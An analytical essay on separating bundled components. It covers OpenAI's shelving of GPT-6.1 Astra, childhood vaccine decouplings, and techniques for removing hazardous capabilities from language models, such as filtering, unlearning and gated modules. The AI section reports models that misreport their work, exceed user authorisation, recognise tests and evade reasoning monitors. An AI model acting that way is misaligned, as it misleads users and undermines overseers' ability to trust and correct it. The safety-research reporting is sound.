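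Legislators face this problem with bills that have to pass. A member of the US Congress who cannot win a vote on a proposal may attach it to a spending bill, because the other members would have to shut down part of the government to reject that bill. Most US states have rules that help legislators and governors judge proposals separately. Their constitutions limit a bill to one subject, and most of their governors can strike single items from a spending bill and sign the rest.

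Several small additions can pass in the same way. Four components worth −20 each would reduce a package's value from 90 to 10, and the package would still pass. Each of the four would fail the part-by-part test if the developer could leave it out.

The part-by-part test also has a weakness, because its result depends on which releases are available. A developer that never tries to supply A alone can truthfully say that A alone is unavailable. B is then compared with no release at all, and it passes. Similarly, the argument that delay is harmful becomes stronger if a developer puts off separating the components until people urgently need A. So it matters whether the developer could have separated them earlier, as well as whether it can do so now.

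Both tests also add one person's benefit to another person's loss, which many ethicists reject.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task a user had authorised, without checking back with the user.

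The model had improved in other ways. It was less prone to what developers call laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and ensuring that it does nothing unsafe or unauthorised. Persistence and unsafe or unauthorised behaviour may have a common cause, since a model that has learnt to finish the job no matter what has less reason to stop and ask permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work.

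GPT-6.1 Astra might well have passed a test that compared releasing the whole package with releasing nothing. But OpenAI's customers had already had GPT-6 Astra since early September, so the relevant benefit was only the improvement over that model. A needed component does less to offset the risks of the rest of a package when people can already get most of what it offers elsewhere.

One day after shelving the model, OpenAI released a cheaper one, GPT-6.1 Sol. It was ready so soon that OpenAI probably didn't build it as a replacement, but it met part of the same need. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that it nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at coding, operating a computer and professional work for a fifth of the price. On one test of computer use, it came within 2.1 percentage points of Astra, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. In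 a stress test of safety during computer use, it failed 4.3% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the earlier GPT-6 Sol and 2.4% for Astra. The Astra in these comparisons appears to be GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved model. If so, the figures show that customers had a good and fairly safe model at a lower price, but not how it compared with the shelved one. Customers who wanted a more persistent model than GPT-6 Astra still had to wait.

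A substitute changes the sum for a delay. If people have a substitute worth s a year while they wait, waiting yields 90(1−d) + sd, and it is better than shipping at once when

L > (55 − s)d

If separation takes six months and there is no substitute, L has to exceed 27.5 to justify waiting. A substitute worth 40 a year lowers that threshold to 7.5. If the substitute is worth more than the package's yearly value of 55, waiting is better even without any irreversible harm.

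On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it presented as its most capable model for complex professional work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that by then the company had cut its most capable systems off from the internet and resumed training them after a brief pause. The delay for customers was at most seven weeks, measured from the start of October.

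It is less clear that OpenAI used those weeks to separate the persistence from the misconduct. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it does what people intend, particularly in long tasks with tools. That suggests OpenAI had avoided or corrected much of the tendency to exceed authorisation. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, they do not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra reports more honestly than GPT-6.1 Astra did.

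The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. A model that can recognise a test may behave better there than in real use, so the similar scores may overstate how well the new model behaves.

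## Three vaccines whose components were separated

Vaccination programmes have been separating combined products for longer than AI developers have. In 1975, Japan stopped giving infants one component of a combined childhood vaccine. In 2016, more than 150 countries dropped one component of a different vaccine within a few weeks. In 2025, US government advisers voted against giving toddlers another combined vaccine as a single injection, although all its components would remain available separately.

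### Whooping cough and the whole-cell vaccine

The DTP vaccine protects against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), which can kill infants. Its diphtheria and tetanus parts are toxoids, which are bacterial poisons made harmless. The original pertussis part is cruder. It consists of whole killed bacteria, with all their molecules, so it is called the whole-cell vaccine. US pertussis cases fell from 157 per 100,000 people a year in the early 1940s to fewer than 1 in 1973, according to the review *Pertussis resurgence*. But products varied in quality. *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)* reports that in later trials, four of five whole-cell vaccines prevented between 83% and 98% of cases with symptoms, while the fifth, an American one, prevented only 36% to 48%.

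Most of the side effects came from the pertussis part. *Nature and rates of adverse reactions associated with DTP and DT immunizations* (Cody, Baraff and colleagues, 1981) compared children who received the full vaccine (DTP) with those who received only the diphtheria and tetanus parts (DT). Pain at the injection site followed 51% of the 15,752 DTP doses and 10% of the 784 DT doses. Nine children had convulsions after DTP, or one per 1,750 doses, and another nine went limp and unresponsive for a time. The researchers found no lasting harm in any of them. The study included too few DT doses to show how many of the convulsions were due to the pertussis part, because even at the DTP rate, fewer than one convulsion would be expected in the DT group.

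Parents were more afraid of permanent brain damage, which some doctors had reported after vaccination. Much of that evidence has since weakened. Berkovic, Harkin and colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain damage had been blamed on the vaccine and found that 11 had a mutation in a gene linked to a severe form of childhood epilepsy (*De-novo mutations of the sodium channel gene SCN1A in alleged vaccine encephalopathy*, 2006). The vaccine may have brought on a first seizure in such children, but they would probably have developed the disease without it.

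Japan had to decide three decades before that finding. Its doctors had seen fever in 10% of children after DTP and redness in 50% to 60%, but *Vaccine chronicle in Japan* notes that the public still accepted the vaccine. In the winter of 1974–75, two infants died within 24 hours of an injection. The government suspended the vaccine, then allowed it again with the starting age raised from three months to two years. Some doctors gave DT instead.

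Published accounts disagree about how long the break lasted. *Bordetella pertussis population dynamics and phylogeny in Japan* puts the suspension at two months, while *The relationship between mucosal immunity, nasopharyngeal carriage, asymptomatic transmission and the resurgence* describes seven years without any pertussis vaccine. The shorter figure fits better with the other histories, but the difference hardly mattered for infants. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), nearly 80% of Japanese children were getting the vaccine in 1974, but only 10% of infants were getting it in 1976. The new starting age also left children unprotected in their first two years, when pertussis is most likely to kill them.

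According to the CDC, Japan had 393 cases of pertussis and no deaths in 1974. In 1979, at the peak of the epidemic, it had more than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths. Nobody has shown that the vaccine caused the two deaths that led to its suspension. Even if it did, pertussis killed about twenty times as many people in 1979 alone.

Pertussis comes in waves every few years, so comparing a quiet year with a peak year exaggerates the change. Two studies give better evidence that the loss of coverage was to blame. *Impact of anti-vaccine movements on pertussis control* (Gangarosa, Galazka and colleagues, 1998) found the disease 10 to 100 times less common in countries that had kept coverage high than in countries where opposition had disrupted vaccination. The study of the Japanese bacteria, which does not depend on how many cases doctors reported, used mutations in stored samples to infer that the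 bacterial population had grown from around 1974. That method cannot date the growth to a single year, but the result agrees with the case counts.

Japan had removed the riskier component without replacing it, although that component was needed. DT was safer but offered no protection against pertussis. In 1981, Japan introduced a replacement, an acellular vaccine that contains a few purified proteins from the bacterium instead of the whole cell. It caused fewer reactions, and cases fell again as coverage recovered.

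### What the acellular vaccine left out

At first the acellular vaccine seemed to offer all the benefit of the whole-cell vaccine with much less risk. In a Swedish trial, Gustafsson, Hallander and colleagues (1996) found that an acellular vaccine with five purified components prevented 85% of cases, compared with 48% for a whole-cell vaccine. By 1997 the United States was recommending acellular vaccines for all five childhood doses. But the whole-cell vaccine in that trial was the weak American one, and the researchers followed the children only through their early years, so they could not tell how long protection would last.

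Klein, Bartlett and colleagues examined this in California, where pertussis broke out in 2010. In *Waning Protection after Fifth Dose of Acellular Pertussis Vaccine in Children* (2012), they found that a child's odds of catching pertussis rose by an average of 42% each year after the fifth dose. A year later, they found that teenagers who had received four acellular doses as small children had more than five times the odds of catching pertussis compared with those who had received four whole-cell doses. The uncertainty is wide, from about 2.5 to 12.5 times, but even the low end is a large difference.

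The new vaccine may also do less to stop the bacterium from spreading. Warfel, Zimmerman and Merkel (2014) infected vaccinated baboons with pertussis. Both vaccines kept the animals from falling ill, but those given the acellular vaccine carried the bacteria for longer and could infect others. If people respond the same way, an acellular vaccine does less to protect infants who are too young to be vaccinated and depend on the people around them not being infected.

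It is less certain that the change of vaccine caused the return of pertussis in countries such as the United States and Britain. The review that describes Japan's seven-year gap also cites an analysis of 20 countries that changed to acellular vaccines, and disease trends varied widely among them. Countries also differ in birth rates, vaccination schedules, earlier immunity and quality of surveillance. It is well established that protection fades faster with acellular vaccines, but not how much this contributed to each country's resurgence.

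The loss may have occurred partly because the same ingredients caused both the reactions and the lasting protection. Some molecules in the bacterial cell wall provoke fever and also stimulate the immune system. Manufacturers removed both effects when they purified the vaccine. Most low- and middle-income countries still use whole-cell vaccines. Where pertussis kills many infants, stronger protection can justify more fever.

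### The type 2 strain in oral polio vaccine

Poliovirus exists in three types, and immunity to one gives little protection against the others. For decades most countries used a trivalent oral vaccine, which contained weakened live viruses of all three. Oral vaccine is cheap, and health workers can give it as drops. The weakened viruses multiply in the child's intestine and produce immunity there, which makes the child less likely to pass on polio. The injected vaccine, which contains killed virus, protects against paralysis but does less to stop the virus from spreading through the gut.

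A live virus can also change, because polioviruses make copying errors as they multiply. The weakness of the type 2 vaccine strain depends mainly on two small genetic changes, so a few errors can undo it. The restored virus sometimes paralyses the vaccinated child or someone close by. *Type 2 poliovirus detection after global withdrawal of trivalent oral vaccine* puts this at about one or two cases per million people vaccinated, for oral vaccine in general. More rarely, about once per 500 million, the virus starts an outbreak. It soon runs out of people to infect where most are immune, but where vaccination coverage is low, it can pass from child to child for months and regain the strength of wild polio.

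Virologists can estimate how long a strain has been spreading by counting its mutations. According to *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*, which covers 2017 and 2018, polioviruses pick up about ten changes a year in the gene for one surface protein. Virologists classify a type 2 strain as vaccine-derived once it has at least six of these changes, which take about seven months to build up.

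By 2015 the type 2 component protected people only against type 2 virus derived from the vaccine itself and any that might escape from a laboratory, because nobody had caught wild type 2 polio since 1999. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015) reports that outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus had caused 686 cases of paralysis since 2006, more than 97% of them from type 2. The component also interfered with the immune response to types 1 and 3, so a vaccine without it protected better against those types.

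### The conditions for withdrawing it

Countries could not safely drop type 2 one at a time. A country that went on using it could export the virus to neighbours whose children no longer had immunity. The World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners therefore planned a simultaneous change to a bivalent vaccine with only types 1 and 3. WHO's advisers set five conditions:

- Countries would add at least one dose of injected vaccine, which covers all three types, to their routine schedules.
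- They would have access to a bivalent oral vaccine licensed for routine use.
- Health authorities would have plans to detect and stop type 2 outbreaks, including a stockpile of oral vaccine containing only type 2.
- Laboratories and manufacturers would complete the first phase of containing their type 2 viruses.
- An independent commission would confirm that wild type 2 was extinct.

The advisers also wanted persistent type 2 outbreaks to have stopped for at least six months beforehand. The commission declared wild type 2 eradicated in September 2015, and all countries with the trivalent vaccine had stopped using it by May 1, 2016.

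Two of the safeguards were weaker than they had seemed. Manufacturers could not make enough injected vaccine, and the last countries did not introduce it until April 2019, three years after the switch. Some outbreaks had also not ended by the time of the switch. *Immunization Against Poliomyelitis and the Challenges to Worldwide Poliomyelitis Eradication* reports that some earlier vaccine-derived strains kept circulating after it. Even where children received the injected vaccine on time, it could not replace the intestinal immunity that the oral vaccine had given.

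### The outbreaks after 2016

Together with the added injection, the withdrawal immediately reduced one harm, preventing an estimated 150 to 300 cases a year in which the vaccine directly paralysed someone.

Type 2 outbreaks increased. Forecasters had expected them to fall towards zero within four years, assuming that health authorities would quickly control any that appeared. In a later report in the series, *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*, Alleman, Jorba and colleagues (2020) found more outbreaks, over a wider area, than forecast. By September 2020 the outbreaks had reached 24 countries. According to an early count for 2020, vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralysed 918 children, compared with 140 paralysed by wild polio. Later counts put the type 2 figure above 1,000.

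The emergency stockpile contributed to the problem. Health workers had to use the type 2 oral vaccine again to stop outbreaks, because only a live vaccine reliably stops the virus from spreading. They were now giving it in places where every child born since 2016 lacked intestinal immunity to type 2. Vaccinating nearly all the children in an area ended the outbreak, but if health workers missed many, the vaccine virus could spread among those children and start another. Bringing the component back was therefore more dangerous than never removing it would have been, and the danger grew with each year's births.

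The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs the campaign, commissioned an evaluation of the switch. The 2024 draft called the switch an "unqualified failure" and counted more than 3,300 children paralysed in the outbreaks that followed. It also faulted the partnership for responding to outbreaks too slowly and on too small a scale.

Some of that harm would have occurred anyway. Before the switch, vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks had been paralysing about 70 people a year. Adding the 150 to 300 other cases that the change prevented each year gives roughly 220 to 370 cases of paralysis a year if countries had kept the old vaccine. The outbreaks after the switch averaged somewhat more than 400 cases a year. On these figures the switch did more harm than good, but the net harm was much smaller than the total number of outbreak cases. The comparison is rough because the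 estimate of prevented cases includes those prevented by the injected vaccine, surveillance misses some outbreak cases, and nobody knows how many outbreaks the old vaccine would have caused if it had stayed in use.

The immediate cause is fairly certain, because laboratories can genetically trace an outbreak strain back to the vaccine. It is much harder to say how much of the harm came from the decision to withdraw type 2 and how much from the way health authorities carried it out, because no group of countries kept the trivalent vaccine for comparison and Covid-19 stopped vaccination campaigns for several months in 2020. The same decision might have succeeded with a faster response and enough injected vaccine, which is roughly what the forecasters had assumed.

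### A more stable type 2 vaccine

Scientists later redesigned the type 2 component. The new version, novel oral polio vaccine type 2 (nOPV2), is still a live virus that multiplies in the intestine, but they altered its genetic material so that it needs more mutations to become dangerous again and is less prone to swap genes with related viruses. Health workers first used nOPV2 against outbreaks in March 2021, under an emergency authorisation. It appears to cause new outbreaks far less often than the old strain, though it has started a few where vaccination coverage was poor.

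This decoupling is more precise than the 2016 switch because it keeps the live type 2 virus and reduces only its tendency to revert. It came almost five years after countries stopped using the old strain routinely, and a secure supply has taken even longer. In February 2026 an Indian company, Biological E, became a fully approved manufacturer, with an expected output of 600 million doses a year, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Polio News* (2026).

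The outbreaks have become smaller but have not ended. Worldwide, type 2 cases fell from more than 1,000 in 2020 to about 400 in 2023. Down To Earth's *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* reports that WHO's African Region recorded 183 detections of poliovirus between January and July 2026, 33% fewer than in 2024. Vaccine-derived type 2 accounted for 133 of them. The detections include virus found in sewage and in healthy people, not only in paralysed children. Burundi, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, the Republic of Congo and Uganda have ended their type 2 outbreaks. WHO remains concerned about recent increases in types 1 and 3, both of which are still in the routine oral vaccine. To eliminate the risk from vaccine-derived virus, countries will eventually have to stop using those two types as well.

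### Measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox in one injection

The third vaccine, MMRV, adds protection against varicella (chickenpox) to the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR). The United States licensed it in 2005. Its extra risk comes from combining the vaccines in one injection, not from any single ingredient. A child can get the same protection without that extra risk from MMR and a separate varicella vaccine at the same visit.

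The risk is a febrile seizure, a convulsion brought on by fever. It frightens parents but rarely does lasting harm, and 2% to 5% of young children have one at some point from any cause. *Real-World Safety of Concurrent Measles–Mumps–Rubella and Varicella Vaccination in Korean Infants* summarises American findings that, among children aged 12 to 23 months, a first dose of MMRV nearly doubled the risk seven to ten days after vaccination, compared with separate injections. That is one additional seizure per 2,300 to 2,600 doses. The combined vaccine contains several times as much varicella virus as the separate varicella vaccine, which may cause more fever, but researchers have not established the mechanism.

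The causal claim is stronger here than in the other two cases. *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* lists several studies that compared the combined and separate injections. One estimated 4.3 extra seizures per 10,000 doses, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 5.6. Another found 2.2 times the risk over a slightly longer period, and a third found three to four times the risk. The estimates differ, but all show more seizures after the combined injection, at the time when the measles vaccine usually causes fever.

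As these data came in, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, whose outside experts advise the CDC, dropped its preference for the combined vaccine in 2008 (*Varicella vaccination in Europe*). *Use of Combination Measles, Mumps, Rubella, and Varicella Vaccine* (Marin, Broder and colleagues, 2010) sets out the policy that followed. Doctors considering MMRV for a first dose before the age of four were to explain the benefits and risks of both the combined vaccine and separate injections. The CDC recommended separate injections unless the parents preferred MMRV. For the second dose, usually given at four to six years, researchers had found no extra seizures, and the committee generally preferred the combined vaccine. By 2025 about 85% of US toddlers were getting their first doses separately.

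### The vote of September 2025 and the court case

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee and appointed new ones. On September 18 the new committee voted 8 to 3, with one abstention, to recommend against MMRV for children under four (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*, *Time*). The next day it voted to end coverage of the combined vaccine for that age group under Vaccines for Children, the federal programme that supplies free vaccines to about half of US children. The CDC adopted the new advice in October.

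The change lasted until March 16, 2026, when Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, suspended the appointments of 13 members and all the votes the new committee had taken. He ruled that Kennedy had broken the law on advisory committees by choosing unqualified people, so the decision does not settle whether the MMRV advice was medically sound. Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026) explains that insurers and the federal programme would keep covering the previously recommended vaccines. Parents of toddlers can again choose either form, with separate injections as the default.

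The government appealed the suspension of the members but not the ruling on the votes, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on October 6. At the end of that month it had not ruled, and the health department was looking for new members, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* in tdefender, a newsletter of Children's Health Defense, a campaign group that has tried to join the case. Murphy's order is preliminary, and a properly constituted committee could vote against MMRV for toddlers again.

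### One more injection

Supporters of the 2025 vote can point out that separate injections give the same protection with fewer seizures. Clinics already stock the separate vaccines, so children need not go unprotected as they did in Japan after 1975. South Korea has never adopted MMRV and routinely gives the MMR and varicella vaccines separately at the same visit. A seizure soon after a vaccination may also put parents off later doses, even if the child recovers fully.

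Those who want to keep the option answer that the old advice had already removed most of the risk. If 15% of US toddlers get MMRV, that is about half a million first doses and some 200 extra seizures a year, nearly all without lasting harm. If doctors follow the advice, the parents have also heard about the risk and chosen the combined vaccine anyway. The vote would have taken that choice away mainly from families who rely on the federal programme, because private insurers had promised to keep covering the vaccines on the earlier schedule until the end of 2026.

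Separate delivery means another injection for the child, and some parents will postpone it or never come back for it. *Varicella vaccination in Europe* reports that in most European countries parents and carers usually do not accept more than two vaccines at one visit. In the 2026 *Rationale for Recommending Varicella Vaccination Into the Swedish National Immunisation Programme*, Swedish experts noted that health workers there want some visits without any injection, so that children do not associate every visit with pain. The expert panel in the review of low- and middle-income countries favoured MMRV as the first dose because it judged that the benefits greatly outweigh the seizures.

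Even a small number of missed doses could offset the benefit of separate injections. If separate injections prevent one seizure per 2,400 children but cause 1% of those children to miss the varicella vaccine, 24 children go without protection against chickenpox for every seizure prevented. Most who caught it would recover without trouble, but a few would develop pneumonia or serious skin infections, and some could infect people with weak immune systems.

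Nobody has measured that 1%, and it may be too high for the United States. Most toddlers there already receive the two vaccines separately, and about 90% have had each of them by the age of two, so few seem to get one and miss the other. But those figures mostly describe families who accept two injections. A ban would affect the 15% who choose MMRV, and a larger share of those parents may put off the second injection. To find out, researchers would have to follow children whose parents wanted the combined vaccine and could not get it.

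## Removing a capability from a language model

An AI developer can't take a finished model apart and keep only the capabilities it wants, as Japan's vaccine makers could with the proteins of the pertussis bacterium, because nothing in the weights marks out virology or hacking. It has to control capabilities through training instead. It can leave a subject out of the training text, or train the finished model to lose it. It can also confine the subject to a detachable part, either by adding that part to a model that never saw the subject, or by training the model to store the subject there while it learns everything else.

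Researchers judge the removal by checking whether the model has lost the dangerous knowledge without losing much else, and whether further training restores that knowledge. For biology they often use WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that experts wrote to cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model must rate each answer without seeing the others.

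### Filtering the training text

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and each on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The models had the same design and differed only in what the researchers had filtered out of the training text.

The full filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents pass this search and need no further check. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then determines which of the remaining documents to drop. The word search takes little computation, and because it clears most of the text, the classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

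In the main stage of training, the researchers used only the word search and removed every document it flagged, or 8.42% of the total. In the shorter final stage, they tried filtering with and without the classifier. The word search alone removed 9.36% of the documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, so nearly half of the documents the word search flags may be harmless.

On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and the researchers saw no loss on subjects outside biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Further training on harmless text (Wikipedia articles) left the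 filtered models' scores unchanged, but it soon undid a rival method that works on the finished model.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer before each question, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. The researchers point out that a person who can find such a passage gains little from the model, since they could read it themselves. This argument is weaker for a very capable model, which might explain the passage and work out the next step.

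The researchers also tried mixing deliberately false biology into the training text. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the models' scores.

Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, looked for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, with and without the filter. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a reduction of 33%, because it counts only what the model knew beyond guessing:

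(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Two-thirds of that knowledge therefore remained. The filtered model did not do significantly worse on any test of harmless capabilities, including one on ordinary chemistry and biology.

Two differences likely explain why the effect was smaller than O'Brien's. Anthropic's unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject to begin with, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had trained theirs until it answered half the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Anthropic also reported a cutoff that spared harmless text, while O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

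Chen and colleagues did find that a classifier can perform better on test samples than on real training data. They compared six kinds of classifier on sample documents written by AI models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, was the most accurate but was too expensive to run on the whole training set. Anthropic used a much smaller model instead, and in one version added Sonnet as a second check. The model trained on the doubly checked text did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the samples.

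### Unlearning after training

A developer that has already trained its model can't filter the training text without retraining the model from scratch, but it can try unlearning. The developer adjusts the model's weights until it does badly on a set of examples to forget, while trying to maintain its performance on a set to keep.

There are several ways to make a model perform badly on dangerous tasks. The simplest is to run ordinary training in reverse, so that the model becomes less likely to produce the dangerous text. Circuit breaking, the alternative method in O'Brien's study, changes the network's internal activity in response to such text until it no longer resembles the original activity. A third method, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible across all possible next words.

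As is usual with unlearning, most of the knowledge that MaxEnt suppressed came back when Roland and colleagues trained the model a little more on the missing subjects. Earlier research quoted by O'Brien and colleagues suggests this happens because further training usually puts a thin "wrapper" around a capability and leaves the capability itself in place.

Circuit breaking lowered the scores of O'Brien's models on ordinary multiple-choice questions more than filtering did. Unlike filtering, it also stopped the models from using an answer in a passage they were given. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied such a passage.

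Unlearning also tends to damage harmless knowledge near the target, as Kale and Harris found. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposes a way to protect that knowledge. The method starts with harmless questions from the same field, such as how to check a security patch, and records the activity they produce at a given layer of the network as a long list of numbers. A standard calculation then finds the few directions that account for 95% of this activity. Unlearning may change the layer only in ways that don't depend on activity along those directions.

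A layer of this kind multiplies h by a table of weights, W. If unlearning changes the table by ΔW, the shielded version computes

output = Wh + ΔW·P·h, where P = I − VVᵀ

and I is the table that leaves h unchanged. P deletes whatever part of h lies along the protected directions. If all of h lies along them, Ph is 0 and the output stays exactly as it was. The guarantee doesn't cover harmless questions that are unlike the recorded ones, or the 5% of activity outside the protected directions. On average, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions available in the layers that Ronchetti changed, so there was plenty of room left for unlearning.

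The method reliably preserved the harmless skill but was uneven at removing the dangerous one. The share of dangerous requests the model complied with fell from 22.5% to 3.9% for Qwen3.5-4B, but only from 30.6% to 23.3% for Gemma-3-4B. Both models kept answering the matching harmless questions correctly. A faster version, which edits the weights in a single step, lowered scores on a multiple-choice cyber test by 7 percentage points in one model and 2 in another. Both versions of the method resisted Ronchetti's attempt at retraining, but that attempt was much shorter than O'Brien's, and the models had only 3 to 4 billion weights.

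### Marking knowledge instead of erasing it

A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject may be bad at recognising it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the answer it has to withhold. They continue training a finished model on biology papers, with a special marker in front of each sentence that a scoring program rates as hazardous. They then train the model to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The provider leaves the marker out when serving the public, so users get the refusal.

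They compared this with two alternatives on Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. The first, refusal training, used the same refusals but never showed the model the dangerous answers. The second, RMU, is a common unlearning method that corrupts the model's internal representation of the subject.

| Version of the model | Dangerous questions correct | General and biology questions correct |
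|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Marking | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Scores can fall below 25% because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Refusal training alone was the safest method, but it made the model much less useful because the model refused harmless questions that sounded like harmful ones.

Marking seems only a little better than unlearning, but the difference was greater when the model had to write its own answers. The marked model refused 88% of the dangerous questions. The unlearned model refused almost none and mostly gave wrong answers, which can still contain usable details. AI judges found such details in 13.8% of the unlearned model's responses, compared with 6.9% of the marked model's and 45% of the original's. However, the marked model also refused 30% of harmless virology questions, none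 of which the original had refused.

Lee and colleagues tested their explanation by varying the share of dangerous answers in the training examples that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that had learned more of the dangerous material tended to refuse more selectively. The correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 runs), so learning the material seems to help but doesn't fully explain the selectivity.

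Marking leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights and may add to it. Users could not bypass the refusals by typing the marker into a question, but Lee and colleagues assume throughout that the provider keeps the weights private.

### Branches and adapters

A developer can also train a base model on data filtered to exclude a dangerous subject, such as virology, and then train a copy on that subject for the users who need it. The base model never learnt the subject, so it should resist retraining as well as any other filtered model.

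Storing a full copy for every subject is expensive. An adapter is a smaller addition that leaves the base model's weights as they are. The usual kind, known as LoRA, adds the product of two thin tables, A and B, to a layer's own table:

output = Wh + BAh

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With A and B each 16 numbers wide, the adapter adds about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the size of W. The developer can keep one base model on its servers and apply the adapter only for certain users.

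An adapter's small size limits how much it can learn, so it may do less well when there is a lot of text on the subject. Learning a subject late can also make a model worse at what it learnt before. Freezing the base model's weights prevents permanent damage, but the adapter can still interfere with that earlier learning while it is on, so Roland and colleagues mixed some ordinary text into the adapter's training.

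### Steering a subject into one part of the network

Gradient routing puts what the model learns about a dangerous subject in its own part of the network from the start. In ordinary training, a program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on the current text. The results make up the gradient, which the program uses to adjust all the weights. With gradient routing, the developer blocks parts of the gradient depending on the text's subject, so that text on a dangerous subject changes mainly the weights set aside for it. Deleting those weights afterwards removes most of what the model learnt from that text.

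In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried to remove one subject, forests, from a small language model trained on children's stories. They added extra units to some layers and steered into them what the model learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which were a fifth of the total. After training, they deleted the extra units and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage. When they had labelled only some of the forest stories, this removed the subject better than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data.

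Another experiment by Cloud and colleagues may explain how. They steered the word "California" into one position in a network's internal activity. Related words they had not steered, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same position. They call this absorption. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, it also tends to pick up related unlabelled material.

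### Modules that the developer can switch off

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland and colleagues extend this idea to several subjects at once. They call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. At each layer, an ordinary network has a block of units that processes the incoming activity. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The layer computes

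h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the activity coming in and h_out is the activity going out. E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is a switch set to 1 or 0. The core's switch, m₁, is always 1. With four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, the setting (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives a user the general model plus virology.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts take part:

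- On a core batch, which contains general text, the core is active and the program updates it. Sometimes the program also switches on one random module and updates that too, so that the core learns to work with or without modules. In the main experiment it did this for 20% of core batches.
- On an auxiliary batch, which contains text on one sensitive subject, the core and the matching module predict the text together. The program always updates the module. It updates the core and the other shared weights only some of the time, which in the main experiment was half the time.

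Under the second rule, updating the core more often improves the model's skill at the sensitive subject but leaves more of that skill in the core after the developer switches off the module. Unlike a filtered model, the core of a GRAM model has therefore had some training on virology, and only experiments can show how much it retains.

The researchers measured this by the model's loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts a text. Because equal reductions in loss take more and more training, they converted it into a compute ratio:

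compute ratio = S(loss of the model being tested) / S(final loss of the ordinary model)

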